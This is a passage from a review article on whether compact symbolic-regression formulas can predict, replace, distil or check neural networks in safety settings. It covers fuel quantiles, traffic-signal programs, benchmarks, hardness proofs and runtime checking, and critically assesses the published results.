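Ordinary symbolic regression predicts an average, but for safety we often want a limit that the outcome will rarely exceed. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) changes PySR's error measure to estimate such a limit. To estimate the value that 90% of outcomes stay below, it multiplies the size of each error by 0.9 when the prediction is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high. The search therefore favors formulas whose predictions are too high about nine times out of ten.

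The researchers tested the method on 122 data sets against a linear model, a single decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many trees. Coverage error is a useful measure for safety. If only 85% of outcomes stay below a limit that should hold for 90%, the error is 5 percentage points. The second column of the table shows results from a harder test, in which they trained the models without the highest tenth of values of the most informative input, then tested them on that tenth.

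| Method | Average coverage error, ordinary test | Average coverage error, highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved formula | 4.9 points | 19.2 points |
| LightGBM | 3.9 points | 26.0 points |
| Decision tree | 6.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Linear model | 28.7 points | 56.3 points |

The formulas, which had an average complexity of about 10, nearly matched LightGBM on familiar inputs and did better on unfamiliar ones. LightGBM may have been at a disadvantage in the second test because the researchers used it to identify the most informative input. None of the methods was reliable on unfamiliar inputs. If an error of 19 points were all on the dangerous side, 29% of outcomes would exceed a limit that only 10% should exceed. The comparison did not include a neural network.

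The researchers also applied the method to the fuel consumption of Boeing 777 flights, to help an airline load enough fuel. This formula estimates the amount, in kilograms, that 90% of flights stay below:

```
fuel = 2360.4·v² + D·(n + 2126.03) / (238.2·v + 0.45·w)
```

D is the distance in kilometres, n the number of passengers, w the average wind, and v a "speeding factor" that is 1 for a normal flight. On the airline's data, 91% of flights used less fuel than the estimate. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst conclude from the v² term that speeding leads to extreme fuel use.

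However, v also appears in the denominator of the second term, which is much larger. For a flight of 6,000 km with 300 passengers and no wind, raising v from 1 to 1.1 lowers the estimate from about 63,500 kg to 58,400 kg. The formula implies the opposite of the published conclusion for any flight longer than about 500 km, and an airline that followed it would load less fuel when the pilot planned to fly faster.

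The definition of v may explain this. It rises above 1 both when a late flight makes up time and when an early flight takes longer than planned, so it does not measure speed. The formula passed its accuracy test and was short enough to read, yet its developers drew the wrong conclusion from it. Working out one example by hand would have revealed the problem.

### When an ambulance reaches the junction

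A controller has to handle rare events. In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for traffic lights by having the language model GPT-5.4 write and revise the code. The programs are a few lines long and score each possible green phase. In ordinary traffic on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, they performed about as well as a deep Q-network, which is a neural controller. Average delays were 7.8 to 9.2 seconds for the programs and 7.9 to 9.4 seconds for the network.

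For emergencies, the researchers added a detector for approaching ambulances, a fixed order of priorities, and a separately evolved program that takes over when the detector reports one. The table shows the average delays in seconds, first with an ambulance every five minutes and then every two minutes.

| Controller | Does it know about the ambulance? | Ambulance delay | Delay for all vehicles |
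|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 78.5, then 95.3 | 11.3, then 12.1 |
| MaxPressure, a standard queue-based rule | No | 42.3, then 72.3 | 14.2, then 15.1 |
| Evolved program | Yes | 14.7, then 11.2 | 11.5, then 12.3 |
| Hand-written emergency rule | Yes | 0.8, then 0.5 | 14.8, then 17.2 |

The network did worst, but its training included no ambulances and none of its inputs could distinguish an ambulance from a van. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as a comparison of whole systems. The test does not show whether a network with the same detector and training would have done worse than a program.

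The hand-written rule in the last row uses the same detector and simply turns the light green for the ambulance. It almost eliminated the ambulance's delay, whereas the evolved program kept the ambulance waiting for 11 to 15 seconds but saved the average vehicle 3 to 5 seconds. This trade-off resulted from the fitness function, which gave ambulance delay a weight of 60% and divided the rest between other vehicles and queues.

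The fixed order of priorities guarantees only that the emergency program runs. That program can still leave the light red, so emergency vehicles are not guaranteed to go first, contrary to what Lei and colleagues say. The evolved program fails a requirement that an ambulance never wait for ordinary traffic, while the simple rule comes close to meeting it. The simulation also used a perfect detector, but Lei and colleagues note that real ones based on satellite positioning can lag by 5 to 15 seconds.

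In another test, a broken-down vehicle blocked a lane for five minutes. The evolved program had the lowest average delay, at 10.8 seconds, compared with 11.5 for PI-Light (an older method that searches for formulas) and 12.8 for the network. Again, only the evolved program received a signal that the lane was blocked.

*EvoSignal* (2026) tests a similar system against much stronger competitors, including six neural controllers and three that use language models. On simulated road networks from two Chinese cities, its main program cut waiting time by 17% to 49% compared with the best of 12 competitors in each of five scenarios. The program was evolved on one scenario and used unchanged on the other four. This is strong evidence that a readable program can compete with neural controllers in everyday traffic. But the scenarios differ only in their roads and traffic volumes and include no ambulances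 or accidents, so the result doesn't show how the two compare in emergencies, which SignalClaw also left unsettled.

### Nobody tested the worst cases separately

Each of these studies sets one threshold for an event or reports one average. None gives a separate result for the most dangerous cases, which limits what an auditor can learn from the studies.

| Study | What counted as the event | What has no separate result |
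|---|---|---|
| De La Cruz and colleagues | Glucose below 70 mg/dL | Severe lows, below 54 mg/dL |
| Häfner and colleagues | A wave above 2 times the significant height | Waves above 2.4 times |
| Maris and colleagues | Reaching the density limit | The failures that would do the most damage |
| Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst | Outcomes above the 90th percentile | The 99th percentile or higher |
| Lei and colleagues | An ambulance approaching | The longest wait of any ambulance |

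A model can do well on the mild cases that make up most events and fail on the severe ones. A glucose rule that caught every reading between 54 and 70 but none below 54 would still detect 90% of low readings if one in ten were below 54.

The gap usually comes from a lack of data. By the reasoning used earlier for the 20 bearing failures, an auditor needs at least 59 independent severe events, all caught, to rule out a miss rate of 5%. Readings from the same night don't count as independent. According to the simplest theory of wave heights, waves above 2.4 times the significant height are about 34 times rarer than those above twice that height. Among 10,000 flights, only ten would exceed a fuel limit set at the 99.9th percentile, and a search could easily fit its formula to the peculiarities of those ten. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst point out that this shortage affects every method of estimating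 extreme values from a limited sample.

A neural network needs examples of rare, dangerous events as much as a formula does, so the shortage of examples doesn't favour either. It does make the existing comparisons hard to use, because only the rogue wave study tested a formula and a competitive network on the same rare event with the same information. The network did slightly better in that study.

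Simulation can supply more severe cases when engineers understand the system well enough, as it did for the ambulances. Häfner and colleagues propose another approach for waves above 2.4 times the significant height. A model would predict the shape of the whole distribution of wave heights rather than whether a wave exceeds a threshold, and researchers could then calculate the risk at any height. This would use every wave in the data, but the answer for the largest waves would depend on the mathematical form researchers assumed for the tail. Häfner and colleagues suspect that the tail is flatter than standard theory predicts, which would make the largest waves more common.

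## Can compact formulas replace the neural networks in use today?

A developer who wants a formula instead of a network can search the data for one directly, or train a network first and distil a formula from it. The rogue wave researchers used the second method and lost only a little accuracy, but their network had just five inputs. Networks that analyse X-rays or generate text have thousands, and both methods get much harder as the number of inputs grows.

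### How good are formulas learned directly from data?

The SRBench project, which ran the 2022 competition, has since published a larger comparison. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 symbolic regression programs 30 times each on 24 data sets with at most 51 columns. No program was best on every data set, and some that did badly overall came first on one. For the 12 ordinary prediction problems, the main accuracy measure uses each program's best test result from the 30 runs, so a developer who runs a program once should expect lower accuracy.

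The other 12 data sets came from science, and most have an accepted equation. For each, Aldeia and colleagues list the evolved formula that came closest to the accepted one in size and accuracy. These formulas have 3 to 29 nodes and an R² of 0.86 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the programs recovered only one law from first principles, and only one program recovered it.

Their formula for Kepler's third law is a good example of how misleading a high score can be. The law relates a planet's distance from the sun, a, to the length of its year, and the data covered six planets. With both quantities on a standardised scale, the search returned this formula:

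1.98 × tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78

The formula has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted year cannot exceed 2.76 on this scale, whereas real planets' years keep getting longer with distance from the Sun. If the scale is based on all six planets, the formula correctly gives Saturn a year of about 29 Earth years, but it gives Uranus about 37, when the true figure is 84.

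*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs can recover hidden formulas. It used 1,000 formulas, kept secret so that nobody can tune a program to them. With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, an older genetic programming tool called gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three programs recovered none. The scoring was generous: a formula counted as recovered even if its output was always twice the true value or always too high by the same amount.

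In a separate test on physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Noise and scarce data also lowered its success rate, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude that formula size was the main obstacle. These recovery rates are a better guide to how far to trust a formula outside its training range than to its accuracy within it.

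Neither benchmark includes ordinary neural networks or tree ensembles. The first version of SRBench did compare formulas with standard machine-learning models, but half of its ordinary prediction problems were variations on one artificial family, which biased the results. We therefore have to rely on smaller studies, and they disagree:

- *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that evolved models were competitive with 15 other methods on small samples, and about a tenth of the size of XGBoost's. A tenth may still be too long to read, since Kumar's XGBoost model of earthquake damage had 2,380 leaves.
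- Panja, Younes and Chakraborty (2026), in *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, forecast 132 simulated chaotic systems, dengue cases in Puerto Rico and sea temperatures in the Pacific. They found formulas competitive with tree ensembles and deep networks, but only for one step ahead.
- *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) covers a related kind of readable model, built from logical rules. On 15 tables, XGBoost came first, and a single logic network did about as well as a random forest or an ordinary neural network.
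- Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, compared formulas and networks on two data sets. On California house prices, the formula had an R² of 0.43 and the network 0.77. On the strength of concrete, the gap was 0.10 to 0.84. But their main search, with gplearn, ran for only ten generations and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The most favourable result for formulas comes from tables that follow a short calculation. *TabularMath* (2026) describes tables that programs generated from school mathematics problems. The models trained on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and then had to predict higher ones. PySR, a formula method, got 76.1% exactly right, compared with 7.8% for TabPFN v2.5, a large network already trained to make predictions from tables. However, PySR received only the main inputs of each problem, so it didn't have to work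 out which columns mattered. There were also problems that no formula method solved, including 23 of the 49 that didn't reduce to a simple type such as a linear or quadratic formula.

### Why do extra inputs make the search so hard?

In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) gave the first proof that finding the best formula is NP-hard, as researchers had long assumed. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the best delivery route through hundreds of towns. In *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion by drawing all possible expressions as one large graph. They showed that finding the best formula includes a known hard problem, which is to find the shortest tree that connects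 given points when each point may have only a few branches.

These proofs concern the hardest cases, so a search may still succeed quickly on an easy one. Training neural networks is also hard in the same sense. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that this holds for training even a three-unit network perfectly. Networks are easier to train in practice because their weights can change gradually, and at each step the software can calculate which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error. It can adjust a formula's constants this way too, but it can't gradually turn a plus sign into a multiplication sign, so it has to try each structure separately.

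The number of structures grows very fast. This table counts the formulas that use exactly five or ten operators, chosen from the four of ordinary arithmetic, when each leaf is either an input or a constant:

| Inputs | Formulas with 5 operators | Formulas with 10 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 76 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 784 | 10²² | 10⁴² |

Many of these formulas are equivalent, such as x + y and y + x, but removing the duplicates would not change the overall pattern. The last row corresponds to a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image, which is tiny by modern standards.

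The search is only part of the difficulty with images. A formula that uses each of ten measurements once needs at least 19 nodes (ten inputs and nine operators to join them), which a patient reader can follow, but one that uses each of 784 pixels once needs at least 1,567. A single pixel also lacks the fixed meaning of a table column, such as bearing temperature. If a camera moves slightly, the edge of a crack shifts to the next pixel, and a formula that relied on the first pixel no longer works.

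Text has a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it and a word isn't a quantity that a formula can multiply. Compact formulas therefore work best when someone has already reduced the situation to a few meaningful numbers. This is true of many safety systems, including alarms that depend on temperature, pressure or blood glucose, but not of systems that interpret camera images or doctors' notes.

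### What have language models changed?

A language model can make the search more efficient by suggesting which equations to try. PySR doesn't use the meaning of the columns of numbers it receives, while a language model can read that they are temperature, acidity and bacterial growth, and propose a type of equation that biologists use for growth.

*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model four roles. The generator proposes new equations, the analyst looks for missing terms, the simplifier shortens formulas, and the reviewer looks for invalid or unstable ones. Ordinary software fits the constants and measures the error. A controller then decides which role to use next and which earlier successes or failures to include in that role's instructions. For example, if many recent formulas were invalid, the reviewer gets a list of those failures.

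On invented problems from four sciences, this method solved 48.3% to within 1% using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, up from 25.8% for the best earlier method. However, the measure discards the worst 5% of predictions for each problem, and those may matter most for safety. The main scores also include performance on the training data.

The method also did well on four scientific tasks in a test on inputs outside the training range. The errors below are relative to the variance of the true values, so always predicting the average would score about 1:

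| Task | PySR | A-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation 1 | 0.311 | 0.0002 |
| Oscillation 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0000005 |
| Growth of *E. coli* bacteria | 1.01 | 0.015 |
| Stress in aluminium | 0.130 | 0.054 |

For the bacteria, PySR's formula was no better than the average. Zhao and colleagues took the PySR figures from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the program, so a better-tuned search might do better. The language model, GPT-3.5, may also have seen similar equations in its training data, which would help with a well-studied process but not with a machine whose behaviour nobody has written about. None of the tasks had images or text as inputs, so language models have improved the search only on problems that already suited it.

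### Copying a trained network

Distillation has two advantages over a direct search. A network can label as many new inputs as the developer wants, and it can divide a problem into parts that can be searched separately. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives the example of 100 particles that act on one another. One unknown function describes the force between two particles, and another describes how a particle responds to the total force on it. If there are a million candidates for each function, a direct search has to consider a trillion pairs. If a network has learned the two functions in separate parts, two searches of a million candidates each are enough. In the paper's experiments, this approach recovered the correct force law for all four simulated systems.

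Another experiment used a simulated chaotic system with only a few underlying variables, recorded through many channels. A network learned to compress the channels and predict how the system would change. The researchers then replaced the network's only non-linear part with formulas. The original network was more accurate on the one path it had trained on, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new paths. This is good evidence that a formula can improve on the network it came from when a simple rule exists and the network's design isolates it.

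Networks trained on ordinary data sets are harder to distill into compact formulas. Dhar and colleagues argue that this is partly because networks often learn functions with many small, steep changes that a short formula can't reproduce. They therefore trained networks with one of two penalties for steepness before distilling them. The Jacobian penalty discourages steep changes at the training points, while the Lipschitz penalty limits how steep the function can be anywhere.

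The test covered 20 data sets, with 50 trials each. Formulas from ordinary networks had an average R² of about 0.35. The Jacobian penalty raised it by 0.053 and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036. R² rose on every data set, but three of them account for more than half of the Jacobian penalty's gain, and the typical improvement was about 0.03. On a data set about machine maintenance, R² rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Even with the Jacobian penalty, the formulas for 14 of the 20 data sets explained less than half of the variation.

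These figures measure how well the formulas predicted the real outcomes. Dhar and colleagues don't report separately how closely the formulas matched their networks, so the gain in fidelity is unknown. The penalty can bring a network closer to its formula, but it also made the networks less accurate. On the concrete data, a moderate Jacobian penalty lowered the network's R² from 0.84 to 0.62.

### Can whole networks become programs?

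In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued that people should trust powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. Because proofs about large networks are difficult, they suggested letting a network learn a task and then using other AI systems to extract what it had learned as ordinary code. A machine would also search for the proof. Nobody would need to understand the code or how the machine found the proof, because a short, well-tested program can check even a proof that is millions of lines long.

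In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) built a small version of the extraction step. They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a memory, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software looked for regular patterns in the memory and translated its values into whole numbers. It then used symbolic regression to find the rule for updating those numbers and wrote the rule in Python. The resulting programs solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to solve when asked to write the code itself. But the networks were very small, and every task had a short exact solution.

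Tan and colleagues tried something similar on part of a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It has 28 layers, each with an attention block, which combines information from different words, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The researchers replaced some of the MLP blocks in three steps:

1. They compressed the 1,536 numbers entering a block to 32 weighted sums, and the 1,536 numbers leaving it to 8.
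2. They used PySR to find eight formulas, one for each output, with the 32 sums as inputs.
3. They removed the original block and used the formulas instead, starting with the layers where this did the least harm.

They measured the harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is hesitating between, so lower is better.

| MLP blocks replaced | Perplexity | Gain in speed | Memory saved |
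|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 28 | 10.79 | – | – |
| 1 | 11.24 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 13.34 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 17.17 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 30.52 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

Replacing seven of the 28 MLP blocks with formulas left the other 21 and all 28 attention blocks neural, and the model still used more than 80% of its original memory. The formulas were only slightly better than removing a block entirely. Removing a single block raised perplexity by 0.57, while replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.44. The researchers had chosen the blocks whose removal did the least harm. When they replaced the block in the second layer instead, perplexity rose by almost 2,000.

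Tan and colleagues blame most of the loss on the compression rather than the formulas. They also place the versions with one to seven replaced blocks on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their results seem to contradict the second claim for the larger replacements. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed about 6,050 words or word fragments a second. The version with five replaced blocks had the same perplexity but processed only about 5,300 a second, and the version with seven was slower than Llama and had a higher perplexity.

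This experiment was meant to improve speed, and it did little to help auditing. Each of a formula's 32 inputs is a mixture of 1,536 internal values rather than a named quantity such as temperature, so an auditor could read every operator without learning what the formula does.

Sceptics doubt that this is only a matter of better tools. A model that answers questions about thousands of diseases has to store facts about them, and a program that gives the same answers would have to store those facts too, so it could not be short. A network may also spread one function across many parts, so no single part has a simple formula. Tan and colleagues give this as a reason why distillation fails. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, and that nobody has a good enough model of people, hospitals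 or cities to prove that a system won't harm them.

The objection about length is weaker against Tegmark and Omohundro than against people who want to read the program, because software can check a proof about code that nobody could read. Dickson's objection applies to both groups. Nobody has turned a whole language model into a program that performs as well, so the experiments so far support the sceptics on large models. They do support the proposal for small networks that do one well-defined job, which are all that some safety systems need.

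### When is 99.9% agreement not enough?

A distilled formula can have 99.9% fidelity to a network and still miss every patient in danger. Suppose a hospital uses a network to decide which patients need urgent attention, and out of a million patients it flags only the 1,000 who are in danger. A formula that gives the same answer as the network in 99.9% of these cases disagrees with it on 1,000 patients. If the disagreements fell at random, only about one would involve a patient in danger. But they could also be exactly the 1,000 patients in danger, and then the formula would flag nobody.

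The true result probably lies between these extremes, but there are reasons to expect it to be worse than random. A search that rewards short formulas tends to neglect rare cases. Some dangerous cases also have unusual inputs, on which the network had little training data and may give erratic outputs.

Even a formula that only has to match a network near a single input can match it poorly. Tan and colleagues tested SLIME, a method that fits a separate formula around each case, on five cases from each of two data sets with numerical outcomes. The formulas usually matched the network far better than the straight-line explanations of an older method, LIME. But in four of the ten cases, the formula matched the network worse than a constant would have.

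An auditor who checks the formula therefore learns little about the system in use unless the formula has replaced the network or someone has established a limit on how far the two can differ.

Suppose the formula and the network both return a risk between 0 and 1, the alarm sounds at 0.5, and someone has proved the two risks never differ by more than 0.03. If the formula gives at least 0.60 to every patient with an oxygen saturation below 85%, the network must give them at least 0.57, so it will sound the alarm too. But not every safety property carries over. If the formula's risk rises by 0.01 when a patient's oxygen saturation falls, the network's risk could still drop by as much as 0.05, from 0.03 above the formula's to 0.03 below it.

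Proving such a limit requires analysing the network itself, which brings all the difficulties of neural network verification. If a solver can do that, proving the safety property of the network directly may be simpler. Sampling is easier but gives a weaker result. If the two models agree on 3,000 randomly chosen patients who are in danger, an auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of such patients. The sample has to be drawn from patients in danger, because 3,000 patients drawn from the whole million would include only about three who are in danger.

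### Using a formula to check a network

A more modest option is to keep the network and run the formula beside it. Whenever their risk estimates differ by more than 0.03, the system uses the formula's answer or calls a doctor. As with the guards in SEVerA, nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. Engineers already use this idea in control systems. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes pairing a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable one that takes over when the first is about to leave the safe range. The rule-based system that caught GPT-4's errors in reports on medical scans worked similarly.

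The formula has to be accurate enough that its disagreements with the network are worth reviewing. If the two disagree in 0.1% of a million cases, doctors have 1,000 cases to review. At 5%, they have 50,000, and they will soon start approving the network's answer without looking. The formulas that Dhar and colleagues distilled from most of their data sets would be far too inaccurate for this job.

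A check also works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a turbine's network misses 5% of bearing failures, a formula misses 10%, and the turbine stops if either one predicts a failure. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.5% of failures. If the formula misses everything the network misses, the combination still misses 5%, and the formula adds only false alarms.

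Distillation makes the second outcome more likely, because a distilled formula is trained to copy the network, including its mistakes. A formula learned directly from the same records is more independent, but both it and the network would learn any misleading pattern in those records, such as the low death rate of asthma patients with pneumonia. A formula based on the physics of the bearing, or on data from other turbines, would be a better check than either formula.

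The operator also has to decide in advance which model to follow when the two disagree. If it is always the formula, a proof that the formula always stops the turbine above a certain temperature holds for the whole system. But the system can't use the network's better predictions when the formula is wrong. If engineers can overrule the formula, they may save some needless shutdowns, but the proof no longer covers what the turbine does.
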